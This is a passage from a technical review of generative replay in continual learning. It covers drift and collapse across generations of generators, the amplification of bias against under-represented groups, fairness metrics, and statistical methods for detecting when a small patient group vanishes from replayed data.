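Zverev and colleagues call collapse "an inevitable property" of generative models in this setting. Their chains contain no real data after the first stage, which is realistic for a class that appears only in the first task but too pessimistic for classes and groups that reappear in later tasks. Alemohammad and colleagues found that enough fresh real images in each round prevented the decline.

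The chains also used one dataset and standard generators with no protection against drift. Shin and colleagues' five solvers on MNIST lost almost no accuracy under a similar restriction, although digits are much easier to imitate than flowers.

How the next generator learns from the previous one also makes a large difference. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that plain replay can damage a diffusion model because its noise-removal process changes from task to task. Generative distillation trains the new model to match the old one's noise predictions throughout that process, instead of learning only from finished images. In a comparison by Palma and colleagues, distillation reduced the FID after the last task from 184.9 to 25.5 on one set of small images and from 84.3 to 38.5 on another. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, it fell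 less, from 106.3 to 85.5.

None of these results shows that drift can be held off indefinitely, but a learner that faces only ten tasks doesn't need that. The speed of drift clearly depends on the data and the method. The evidence supports the conclusion that unprotected replay can ruin both images and labels within a few rounds when the images are hard to generate and no real ones are added back, but it doesn't establish that drift is inevitable.

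### When a solver can tell replayed images from real ones

Zverev and colleagues also examined DDGR, a replay method that uses a diffusion model, on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) divided into five tasks. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish real from generated images using the solver's internal features, and it was at least 99.9% accurate at every task. The features already differed after the first task, when the generator had trained only on real images, so the difference did not require errors to accumulate.

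A solver's features can differ between real and generated images without causing it to misclassify either. The features have many dimensions, and the difference might lie along a direction that doesn't affect which class the solver chooses. The linear test measures whether the difference is detectable, but not how many real images the solver misclassifies because of it.

Differences between real and synthetic images can cause errors when a solver is trained class by class. All the real images then belong to new classes and all the synthetic ones to old classes, so the solver can reduce its loss by learning to assign realistic images to new classes. If it does, it will later misclassify real images of old classes as new ones.

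Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, found evidence of this in DeepInversion, which has no generator trained on the data and instead works backwards from the old solver to create images that the solver classifies confidently. After two tasks on CIFAR-100, the features of real first-task images were closer to those of real second-task images than to those of synthetic first-task images, so the solver had grouped images more by whether they were real than by what they showed.

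Their remedy changes how the solver is trained. When learning from new images, the solver only has to tell the new classes apart from each other, so this part of the training no longer rewards separating real images from synthetic ones. Other loss terms preserve the old features and teach the final layer to distinguish old classes from new ones. *Enhancing Consistency and Mitigating Bias* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports final accuracies on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks, of 18.8% for DeepInversion and 46.8% for Smith and colleagues' method. Both methods create their images with essentially the same objective, so much of the damage came from how the solver used the images.

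Hospitals are a different case because each one supplies images of both healthy and sick patients. Knowing whether an image is real or replayed then does little to help the solver predict the diagnosis, unless the disease is more common in the new images than in the replayed ones. If 40% of hospital C's patients are sick and 20% of the replayed ones are, the solver can predict the training labels more accurately by treating realistic images as more likely to show disease.

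### Shrinking weights and moving features

A classifier's final layer usually has one list of weights per class. To score a class, it multiplies each weight by the matching image feature and adds up the results. If all the weights for an old class shrink by the same proportion, its score shrinks by that proportion too, and the classifier tends to assign ambiguous images to newer classes.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues observed this in methods that treat real and synthetic images differently, as Smith and colleagues' does. The weights of old classes were smaller overall than those of new ones, and the gap widened with each task. This was partly because a fixed number of replayed images was spread over a growing number of old classes, but the gap remained when old and new classes had equal numbers of images.

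To look for other causes of the gap in weights between old and new classes, the researchers trained on two equal sets of classes in succession. With real images and the same loss for both sets, the gap disappeared. It returned when synthetic images replaced the real images of the old classes, probably because synthetic images mix features of several classes and pull the weights in inconsistent directions. Using different losses for old and new classes also produced a gap, although on one of three datasets the old classes ended up with larger weights.

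Adding a penalty that kept the weights similar in size raised the method's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.9% to 52.5% with five tasks. The gain was only 0.2 points with ten tasks, which is within the variation between runs, and 0.5 points with twenty. So although shrinking weights are a useful sign of bias towards new classes, correcting them recovers little accuracy here.

Content can drift even when a learner replays internal features instead of images. *Looking through the past* (Khan, Cygert and colleagues, 2023) studied this in Brain-Inspired Replay, which uses a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image's features into a short code, and the decoder reconstructs features from a code. Training on new tasks changes the encoder, so the same features from earlier tasks get a different code. The decoder's generated features also differ from real ones.

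Khan and colleagues penalised differences between the codes of real features and of their reconstructions, kept the new encoder's codes close to the old encoder's, and passed generated features through the old autoencoder ten times before replaying them. In a CIFAR-100 sequence with 50 classes followed by five groups of ten, these three changes successively raised the average accuracy over all stages from 54.2% to 56.2%, 58.5% and 59.8%. When the last 50 classes arrived two at a time, the full method averaged 53.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original method.

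Repeated passes through the model moved the generated codes closer to the real ones, up to a point, which is surprising because repeated copying usually degrades data. A small number of passes, however, lowered accuracy. Features generated by the full method had better precision and recall after each task. But these measurements cover all classes together, and pulling samples towards what the autoencoder reconstructs well could still remove unusual cases.

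### Poor samples as negative examples

Replayed samples that are too inaccurate to teach a solver what an old class looks like can still serve as negative examples for a new class. Graffieti, Maltoni and colleagues (2023) used them this way in *Generative Negative Replay for Continual Learning*. When a solver trains on one new class alone, it can reduce its loss by raising that class's score for every input. Replayed samples counteract this by supplying inputs that should score low for that class.

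In ordinary replay, these samples also change the weights of the old classes. Negative replay blocks that change, so the final-layer weights for the old classes stay as they were after training on real data. Graffieti and colleagues compared the two methods on CORe50, which contains short videos of 50 objects, and on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The table shows average accuracy over all stages of training.

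| Replay method | CORe50, nine stages | ImageNet, 25 stages |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Generated samples, ordinary replay | 34.1% | 18.3% |
| Generated samples, negative replay | 44.6% | 32.7% |
| Stored real samples, ordinary replay | 47.0% | 38.0% |

Ordinary replay of generated samples gave worse results than no replay, but samples from the same generator helped when they were used only as negatives. The benefit on ImageNet was small, as the researchers had expected, because each stage already contained 40 classes that could serve as negatives for each other.

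In a harder CORe50 sequence of 391 stages, each with images of a single class, final accuracy was 52.7% without replay, 58.9% with random features and random labels, and 61.5% with generated negatives. Accuracy reached 67.9% with real negatives, so sample quality mattered, but samples did not have to resemble the old classes to help.

Negative replay stops bad samples from corrupting the old classes' final weights, but it cannot reinforce what the solver has learned about those classes. It would also do little for the small group in the hospital example. Every hospital has images of both disease and no disease, so the solver always learns the two classes together, and blocking changes to the old classes would prevent it from learning anything from replay.

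## What happens to under-represented groups in experiments

The failures described so far can reduce a rare group's share of the generated data, make its samples less varied and give them wrong labels. Whether people in that group are harmed depends on the solver, which may still recognise a group whose images have become scarce, or perform poorly on one that kept its share. Researchers have measured this harm in several ways, which explains some of their disagreements.

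### Five measures of harm

If a group makes up a share *p*₀ of the original distribution and *p*ₜ of the replayed data after *t* rounds of replay, it has lost a fraction 1 − *p*ₜ/*p*₀ of its representation. For example, a group whose share falls from 2% to 0.5% has lost three quarters of its representation.

The other measures compare a solver's predictions for two groups, *a* and *b*, on real test data. Let *Y* = 1 mean that a patient has the disease and *Ŷ* = 1 that the solver predicts it. Then

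$$\begin{aligned}
\text{group accuracy gap}&=|P(\hat Y=Y\mid a)-P(\hat Y=Y\mid b)|\\
\text{demographic parity difference}&=|P(\hat Y=1\mid a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid b)|\\
\text{equal-opportunity gap}&=|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,b)|\\
\text{false-alarm gap}&=|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,b)|
\end{aligned}$$

The equalised odds difference is the larger of the equal-opportunity gap and the false-alarm gap. With more than two groups, researchers often report the largest gap between any pair.

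When the main danger is a missed disease, the equal-opportunity gap is the most relevant measure. Demographic parity ignores whether predictions are right, so even a perfect solver will have a demographic parity difference above zero if the disease is more common in one group.

Suppose 30% of patients in the majority group and 50% in the small group have the disease. In the majority group, the solver detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly predicts disease for 10% of healthy ones, both before and after several rounds of replay. Its performance on the small group changes. The last column shows the results for a useless solver that predicts disease for every patient.

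| | Before replay | After replay | Disease for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group's sick patients recognised | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Small group's healthy patients with false alarms | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Group accuracy gap | 15 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| Demographic parity difference | 21 points | 1 point | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 10 points | 30 points | 0 |
| Equalised odds difference | 20 points | 30 points | 0 |

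After replay, the solver misses twice as many of the small group's sick patients as before. The accuracy gap does not change, because fewer false alarms make up for the missed cases, and the demographic parity difference almost disappears. The useless solver gets a perfect score on three of the four measures. Readers therefore need each group's accuracy to interpret a fairness measure.

These measures are also imprecise for small groups. If the test set contains 100 sick patients from the small group and the solver recognises 80, the 80% rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so one test could easily miss a 5-point change.

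### A chain of generators and classifiers

Shin and colleagues reported no results by group for their chain of solvers on MNIST. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) ran the same kind of chain for longer, on harder images, and measured what happened to groups. Each generator was a variational autoencoder that learned only from its predecessor's images. In every round, a new classifier trained on the current generator's images, labeled by the previous classifier.

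The experiments used four image sets. In the two sets of digits, 70% of one class was coloured green and 70% of the other red, which made colour an easy but unreliable clue to the class. A generator counted as collapsed once its images were useless for training a classifier.

| Image set | What the classifier predicts | Groups | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST (handwritten digits) | Digit below 5, or 5 and above | Red, green | Round 15 |
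| ColoredSVHN (house numbers) | Digit below 5, or 5 and above | Red, green | Round 5 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | "Attractive" or not | Men, others | Rounds 1 to 5 |
| FairFace (faces balanced by race and gender) | Gender | Race, age | Rounds 1 to 5 |

On CelebA, men were the smaller group, at 42% of the original photographs, and their share of the generated faces eventually fell to 0%. A group therefore doesn't have to be rare to vanish. Chance can't explain the loss, because random sampling would almost never remove so large a group within ten rounds, even with only 1,000 images per round. The generators must have been biased towards producing faces that looked female, or at least faces that the group classifier labelled female. This classifier was 98% accurate on real photographs, but here it was applied to badly degraded images, so some of the men counted as lost may have been faces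 with no recognisable gender.

The outcome differed between the image sets. ColoredMNIST's images converged on a shape like an 8, which belongs to the class of high digits. That class came to make up about 80% of the output, while red and green stayed nearly equal. In ColoredSVHN, green digits of one class grew to 60% of the output. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which combination of class and group will dominate. They also varied the group sizes in ColoredMNIST and found little effect. Colour is very easy to imitate, however, so this may not hold for groups that differ in subtler ways.

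According to the main results, FairFace kept its balance of classes and groups while its images decayed. If so, a developer who only counted groups would have missed the decay. But the count is doubtful, because the classifier that identified race was about 80% accurate on white faces and only about 45% on the others, and in an appendix the researchers report a lack of generated faces from non-white groups.

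Most of the early collapse in accuracy on faces came from the first generator, before any generator had learned from another's output. A classifier trained on real FairFace photographs predicted gender with 88% accuracy, while the same kind of network trained on the first generator's images reached only 57%. The experiment shows the effect of a weak generator on faces, and a modern diffusion model might go through many more rounds before accuracy collapsed.

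### The separate effect of labels

In another experiment, Wyllie and colleagues tested only the fourth premise, that the old solver's labels are right. They kept the first generator throughout and passed only the labels down the chain. On the two sets of digit images, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds. On ColoredSVHN, the demographic parity and equalised odds differences each grew by about 20 points. Label errors can therefore widen the gaps between groups even if the images never change, though on these digits this took many rounds. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten rounds, and the equalised odds difference rose by 20 points. A method called STAR, which rebalances the training batches by class and group, reduced the unfairness on the other three image sets but not on FairFace.

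In another experiment, every round's labels came from one fixed classifier trained on real images. This stops errors from passing from one classifier to the next, but when the generators were chained, final accuracy on the digit sets was 10 to 20 points lower than with chained classifiers. The fixed classifier had never seen images as distorted as those from the later generators, while each classifier in the chain had adapted to them gradually.

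The fairness measures gave the opposite ranking. With fixed labels, the last classifiers put every image in the same class, like the useless solver in the table above, and their equalised odds difference on ColoredMNIST fell to zero. The chained classifiers were more accurate, but they ended up predicting the favoured class only for the favoured colour, and their equalised odds difference on ColoredMNIST was about 60 points larger.

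Small changes in each round could add up unnoticed. On ColoredMNIST, the equalised odds difference stayed below 6 points on average when each classifier was evaluated against its predecessor's labels, but grew to more than 20 points against the true labels.

### Gender gaps in a language model

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a better generator, the small public language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions, with equally many from each profession. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written itself.

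The model generated these biographies in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was real. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography from a prompt containing three real examples. The researchers also compared two ways of training. In the recursive version, each round further trained the previous round's model. In the other, each round used the previous round's model only to generate the text and restarted training from the same earlier model.

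To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession *c*, they compared how often the model recognised men and women, then combined the 28 differences:

$$\text{gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\big(\text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}}-\text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}\big)^2}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the percentage of people in the profession whom the model classified correctly. Squaring the differences gives the largest ones the most weight. The table shows the gap in percentage points at each round and the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

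| Training text | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |
| Seeded, recursive | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

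With seeded, recursive training, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points, and it changed far more for some professions. When the alternative was "paralegal", the model at first recognised male attorneys 20 points more often than female ones, and after five rounds the difference was 49 points. For nurses, where the alternative was "physician", the advantage of women over men grew from 9 points to 43. In both cases the model strengthened a stereotype it already had.

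Proskurina and colleagues claim that fairness deteriorates before the usual warning signs of model collapse appear. Their first evidence is that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap was growing. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text. Text that a model has written tends to be easy for it to predict, so the drop doesn't show that the model was still working well. Perplexity also fell to 12.01 when the model trained repeatedly on the real biographies.

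MMLU is a better warning sign. In the seeded, recursive run, it had fallen from 42.1% to 35.5% by round 3, when the gap was still 15.9 points. The gap later jumped to 20.4 points. Only the first round clearly fits the claim, because the gap rose by 2.7 points while MMLU barely moved. But this is weak evidence for the timing, since the gap changed by as much as 4.5 points between consecutive rounds, in both directions.

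With few-shot, recursive training, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell back almost to its starting value. This was hardly a recovery, because by round 5 the model scored at chance level on MMLU and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap for attorneys had disappeared, but the gap for nurses had grown from 9 to 29 points and the gap for teachers from 1 to 25.

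The most convincing part of the study by Proskurina and colleagues is a comparison with real text, reported in an appendix. After four further rounds, the model trained on real biographies had lost nearly as much general knowledge as the seeded, recursive one (34.6% on MMLU against 33.8%), but its gap was 12.6 points, compared with 20.4 for the recursive model. All 20 gaps measured after training on self-written text were larger than any of the five measured with real text only. The self-written text therefore made the model more biased, and a general loss of ability does not explain the increase. Bias can evidently grow without collapse, although the study doesn't establish that bias reliably grows before collapse.

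Whether the bias keeps growing is less clear. In the seeded runs that restarted from the same model, the gap was 17.5 points after one round and 17.9 after five. Most of the harm came at the first step from real to self-written text, so a developer could not prevent it by limiting the number of rounds. Other stereotype tests also gave conflicting results. In the seeded, recursive run, the bias score on the SoFA benchmark doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, but on CrowS-Pairs the model's preference for stereotypical sentences fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

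These results are a reason to be cautious about Marek and colleagues' favourable findings on self-generated replay, because the averages they reported could stay the same while a model became much worse at recognising female attorneys.

### Experiments in which bias did not consistently grow

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) expected bias to grow but found that it often didn't. They replaced 20%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the photographs in two large sets of captioned images with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the original captions. They then trained new models on these sets to match images with text or to write captions, and tested the models for bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone.

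Some biases increased with the number of generated images and others decreased. The models' ability to find the right image for a caption hardly changed, even when the training set of nearly 2.8 million images was entirely synthetic. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. The original photographs may already have had the same biases as the generator, so that replacing them changed little. Stable Diffusion also generated many faces badly, and a model that trains on blurred faces may learn less about gender or ethnicity.

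If the second explanation is right, part of the apparent improvement came from lost information. That loss might be harmless in a model that searches for photographs, but it would matter for a diagnosis that depends on features specific to a group.

The experiment also had only one step from real to generated images, and every prompt came from a real caption. A caption that mentions an elderly woman makes the generator draw one, even if it would rarely do so unprompted. A replay learner would have some of this protection if it kept written descriptions of its old images, but not if it kept only class labels.

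Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, trained a generator, added its images to the original dataset, trained a new generator on the mixture, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. The mixture always contained the original data and images from at most the three latest generators. They filtered out poor images. In each round they trained several kinds of image classifier and compared accuracy across subgroups that the classifiers had no labels for.

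The results varied with the dataset and the classifier:

- On coloured MNIST digits, accuracy and the fairness measures mostly improved slightly. Accuracy on the worst subgroups depended on the network. VGG-19, a large one, improved when the colours were evenly distributed among the digits and got much worse when they were not, while the smaller AlexNet did the reverse.
- On CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, each containing five subgroups, networks trained from scratch treated the subgroups more equally over time. But LeNet, the smallest, lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Networks that started from pretrained weights deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair.
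- On Hard ImageNet, photographs in which the background gives a misleading clue to the object, all the networks came to rely *less* on the background over four rounds.

To explain this variety, Zhang, Liang and colleagues propose that each round multiplies a model's bias *B* by a factor that can be above or below 1:

$$B_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\big(1+\delta_D+\delta_Q(1-q_t)+\delta_U u_t\big)B_t$$

Here γ is the classifier's capacity to resist bias, *q*ₜ is the quality of the generated images, and *u*ₜ is how strongly the generator favours common cases. The constants δ weight the contributions of dataset bias, poor image quality and unbalanced generation. Bias grows if the product of the first two factors is greater than 1.

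The paper presents the formula as a conjecture and doesn't estimate its constants, so the formula cannot yet predict whether bias will grow in a new case. It also implies that a model with no bias stays unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with the GANs mentioned earlier that produced unbalanced groups after training on balanced ones.

The experiments that gave these mixed results kept the original images in use throughout, so they do not contradict the losses in Wyllie and colleagues' chain. Wyllie and colleagues also found that mixing in real data greatly slowed the decline. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias likewise depends on a steady supply of human labels. For a replay learner, it therefore matters which patients still have real data in the mixture.

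### Bias in continual learning without a generator

A continual learner can become unfair even if it never generates images, so some of the harm measured in a learner that uses generative replay may come from learning tasks in sequence rather than from the replayed data.

In *BiasPruner*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2025) measured how bias passes between tasks in medical images. Using a dataset of skin-condition photographs, they gave a classifier two tasks in sequence, each with two diagnoses. In a biased task, one diagnosis had too few images of dark skin and the other too few of light skin, so skin tone became a misleading clue. The test images were balanced.

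Bias in the first task carried over to the second. With plain fine-tuning, biasing the first task lowered accuracy on the unbiased second task from 72.1% to 56.6% and widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin from 13 to 25 points. Bias also carried back to the first task, where accuracy fell when only the second task was biased.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old knowledge by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. A stronger penalty carried more bias from the first task to the second, but less from the second back to the first. With a strong penalty, a biased first task led to an accuracy gap on the second that was 11 points larger than with a weak one. A biased second task lowered accuracy on the first by 12.7 points with the strong penalty and 20.6 points with the weak one.

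The same trade-off probably applies to the replay ratio. If hospital A's data linked a group to the wrong diagnosis, replaying more of hospital A's data would carry that link to hospitals B and C. Replaying less would expose hospital A's patients to biases in the newer data. Perfect replay would not remove this problem, since a model trained jointly on the same data could also learn the misleading link.

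Bayasi and colleagues then used all 114 skin conditions, divided into six tasks, and measured the equal-opportunity gap across skin tones on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.72 with fine-tuning, 0.34 to 0.44 with seven standard continual learning methods, and 0.30 with joint training. Their method, which removes the parts of the network that contribute most to biased predictions, reduced it to 0.20. Joint training is an imperfect reference because its accuracy of 32% was lower than that of most of the standard methods.

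*Time to Fake It* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison with joint training. It trains deepfake detectors on images from 11 generators in sequence, then tests them again on the first generator's images and compares results across demographic groups. After all 11 stages, the detectors had largely kept their accuracy on those images, but most measures of fairness had worsened. Plain sequential training and EWC were among the least fair methods for combinations of gender and skin tone. A detector trained jointly on all the data accumulated so far stayed close to its original level of fairness. Retaining the old data thus protected groups in a way that was hardly visible in average accuracy, and generative replay would have to provide the same protection to match joint training.

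Storing a few real examples doesn't guarantee that protection. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, argue that a small random store of old images will consist mostly of typical cases. In CelebA, for instance, women wear necklaces more often than men. A random store of these photographs would contain few men with necklaces, and a classifier trained on it may learn to treat gender as evidence of a necklace. In the hospital example, a random store of 500 images from hospital A would contain about ten from the 2% group, though those ten would remain real images in every later round.

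### How far the results apply to generative replay

None of these experiments fully reproduces generative replay. Wyllie and colleagues ran chains without new tasks, as did Proskurina and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not run a chain, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues kept access to the original data throughout. Bayasi and colleagues studied a sequence of tasks but did not use a generator.

The most relevant experiment depends on the group. For patients treated only at hospital A, Wyllie and colleagues' chain is a reasonable model, because no real images of these patients arrive after the first round. Their results probably overstate the harm from a good modern generator. They could also understate it, because new tasks would compete with the old ones for share, and their chain had no new tasks. For a group that every hospital treats, the experiments with a permanent supply of real data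 are more relevant, and they give no consistent reason to expect growing bias.

The design of the replay system also matters. *Expert Routing with Synthetic Data for Continual Learning* (2024) fine-tunes a fresh copy of a pretrained generator on each new domain, then reuses a fixed set of synthetic samples, so errors in those samples do not compound from one generator to the next. But the system still replaces real data with synthetic data, and in the restarted runs of Proskurina and colleagues, most of the bias appeared at that step.

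Experiments with replay learners such as Krawczyk and Gepperth's provide direct evidence of harm to classes, but there is very little for groups of people or patients. Capitani and colleagues describe a related method, LwP, which handles misleading clues in continual learning by training its classifier on generated data. They note that its evaluation did not include accuracy on the worst-off group. Khan and colleagues, who improved the replay of internal features, advise users to check carefully for biases that the generator has kept from its training data. Their tests used photographs of objects and animals, so the results cannot show how patients would fare.

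Bayasi and colleagues describe bias in continual learning as largely unexplored, though they list several replay methods for medical images, including one that synthesises images for each class and one that transfers the appearance of earlier domains.

A direct test would train the same solver in four ways: jointly on all the data, in sequence without replay, in sequence with stored real images labelled by the old solver, and in sequence with generated images labelled by the old solver. The difference between the last two would isolate the harm from the generator. The difference between joint training and stored images would include the harm from the old solver's labels, provided that both used the same images in the same proportions. Researchers would need to report each group's number of test cases, accuracy and equal-opportunity gap after every task. They would also need to repeat the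 sequence several times, since different runs can lose different groups.

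## How to detect the drift without the original data

A learner uses generative replay because it no longer has its old data, so it cannot check the replay against that data. The most convenient substitute is the previous model. A developer can check whether the new generator's output resembles the old generator's, or whether the new solver agrees with the old one, but both checks can pass in every round while the drift continues.

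In the earlier example of a generator that under-produces a 2% group by a fifth in every round, the group's share falls from 2% to 1.6% in the first round and from 0.27% to 0.21% in the tenth. After ten rounds the group has lost nearly nine tenths of its original share, even though neither of these single-round changes looks alarming.

In Wyllie and colleagues' chains, classifiers seemed nearly 100% accurate and fairer than they were when judged against their predecessors' labels, even as they got worse on real images. Comparing generators with their predecessors was also misleading about the class and group balance. The researchers could detect the decline only because they had set aside some of the original data for evaluation.

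### What to keep before the data are gone

The simplest reference is a record of summary figures. Before leaving hospital A, a developer can record each group's share of each diagnosis and the average and spread of the image features for each class and group. These figures take up little space and contain no images. But nobody can add a group to the record later, and an average over three patients still reveals something about each of them. Adding noise to the figures would reduce that privacy risk but would make the figures for small groups the least reliable.

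An audit set is more informative. This is a small collection of real images, with diagnoses and group labels, that nobody uses for training. Hospital A can keep its audit set on site, run each new solver on it, and send back only the counts of right and wrong answers. The developer has to choose the images by group, because a random sample would include very few from the 2% group. Setting images aside also leaves fewer for training. If 40 of the group's 200 images go into the audit set, the generator has only 160 to learn from.

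Census data or a disease registry can supply a third reference, the group's share of the population the hospital serves. This can show that a group was under-represented before replay began, which the hospital's own records cannot. But it is a poor guide to drift, because a hospital's patients may differ from the surrounding population, and population figures contain no information about how the images should look.

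Group labels such as ethnic origin are sensitive, and the law may limit who can keep them. The EU's AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. They may process the data only where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards.

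### Counting a group with an imperfect classifier

A developer usually measures a group's share of the generated images with a second classifier that predicts the group. In the hospital example, someone has to train this classifier at hospital A, while labelled images of the group are still available. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021) notes that such a classifier inevitably makes errors. If the group is rare, even a low error rate can cause the images wrongly assigned to it to outnumber those that belong to it.

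Let *p* be the group's true share of the generated images. The classifier recognises a fraction TPR of the group's images and wrongly assigns a fraction FPR of all other images to the group. The share it reports is therefore

$$\text{observed}=\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

and solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a group with a true share of 2% has a measured share of 6.7%, and a group that has vanished has a measured share of 5%. A developer who recorded a 2% share at hospital A and now measures 5% might conclude that the group's share has more than doubled, when the group has vanished.

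Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung tested this correction on real generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023). They paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared the labels with the output of classifiers. According to the human labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were female. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% estimated 61.0%, and one with 86% accuracy estimated 53.2%. After correction, the two estimates were 63.8% and 63.6%.

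For both GANs, the uncorrected estimates were wrong by 5% to 17% of the true share, and correction reduced the error to about 1% on average. Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the measurement error.

The smallest group share in their main tests was about 19%, and uncorrected errors can be much larger for rarer groups. Their classifier was 97% accurate and mistook 1.7% of men for women. If women had made up only 2% of the faces, the estimated share would have been 3.6%, nearly 80% too high.

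Correction also requires accurate values for the two rates. Teo and colleagues measured theirs on real photographs and found that they held well enough for generated faces, but their generators produced good images. Badly distorted images can change the rates. If distortion raises the FPR from 5% to 6.7%, the classifier will label 6.7% of images as showing a group that has vanished. The formula with the old rate will then return a share of 2%, and the developer would think the group had been perfectly preserved.

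Even without distortion, the FPR is hard to measure precisely enough. If the developer estimates it from all 9,800 of hospital A's other images, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. That produces an error of 0.5 points in the corrected share, which is a quarter of the group. Changes in the corrected share are more reliable than its level, because this error largely cancels when the developer compares two rounds using the same classifier, as long as the true FPR stays the same.

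Where a person can recognise the group from an image, checking the flagged images by hand helps. Of 10,000 generated images, the classifier would flag about 670 if the group still had a 2% share, and about 180 of those would really be from the group. If the group had vanished, it would flag about 500, all of them wrongly. Checking a few hundred flagged images would be enough to distinguish the two cases, but radiologists may not be able to tell from an X-ray which group a patient belongs to.

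### How many samples a check needs

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing that a group's share has fallen from 2% to 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the classifier reads *a* at the old share and *b* at the new one, the number of generated images needed is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)}+0.84\sqrt{b(1-b)}}{a-b}\right)^2$$

With perfect labels, *a* and *b* are 2% and 1%, but with the imperfect classifier they are 6.7% and 5.85%, which are much closer in relative terms. If the developer has no recorded share and compares two rounds instead, both estimates contain sampling error, so each round needs nearly twice as many images.

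| Comparison | Perfect labels | TPR 90%, FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|
| With a recorded share of 2% | 1,300 images | 6,500 images |
| With an earlier round | 2,300 images per round | 12,800 images per round |

Generating images takes little compute, so an automatic check on 13,000 of them is usually practical. Wyllie and colleagues tracked group shares with 1,000 generated images per round, which was enough for their large groups. But with the imperfect classifier described here, a check of that size would detect a fall from 2% to 1% only about one time in six.

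Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A developer who tests ten groups in each of ten rounds makes 100 comparisons, and at the 5% significance level about five would raise an alarm even if no share had changed. A fall that continues over several rounds is better evidence of drift than one low reading.

### Comparing features instead of counting

A group can keep its share while its images lose quality or variety, so a count has to be supplemented by a comparison of the images themselves. The usual measure is the FID, which Zverev and colleagues used on their flower images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares their averages μ and covariances Σ in the real and generated sets:

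$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\big)$$

This is convenient for replay because the real side needs only the averages and covariances, which the developer can record before leaving hospital A.

The overall FID is barely sensitive to rare groups. Take a single feature that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the majority and on 3 for the 2% group. If the group vanishes from the generated data, the distance between the real and generated data is about 0.011. Shifting every value by a tenth of a standard deviation would give almost the same distance.

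A Fréchet distance of zero doesn't guarantee good images either. In the earlier example of a generator that can't fit two groups, the wide normal distribution had the same mean and variance as the real data, so its distance from them was zero, although most of its apparent rare cases resembled neither group.

Computing the FID separately for each class fixes part of the problem, and with conditional replay the developer already knows which class each image is meant to show. But a class average can still hide drift in a group within the class, and a separate FID for a small group is unreliable. With the standard 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 200 images. A few dozen features would be easier to estimate, preferably from a network trained on medical images, since one trained on everyday photographs may hardly respond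 to a faint shadow on a lung.

The optimal-transport dataset distance includes the labels in the comparison. It finds the cheapest way to pair the examples of one dataset with those of the other, where the cost of a pair is

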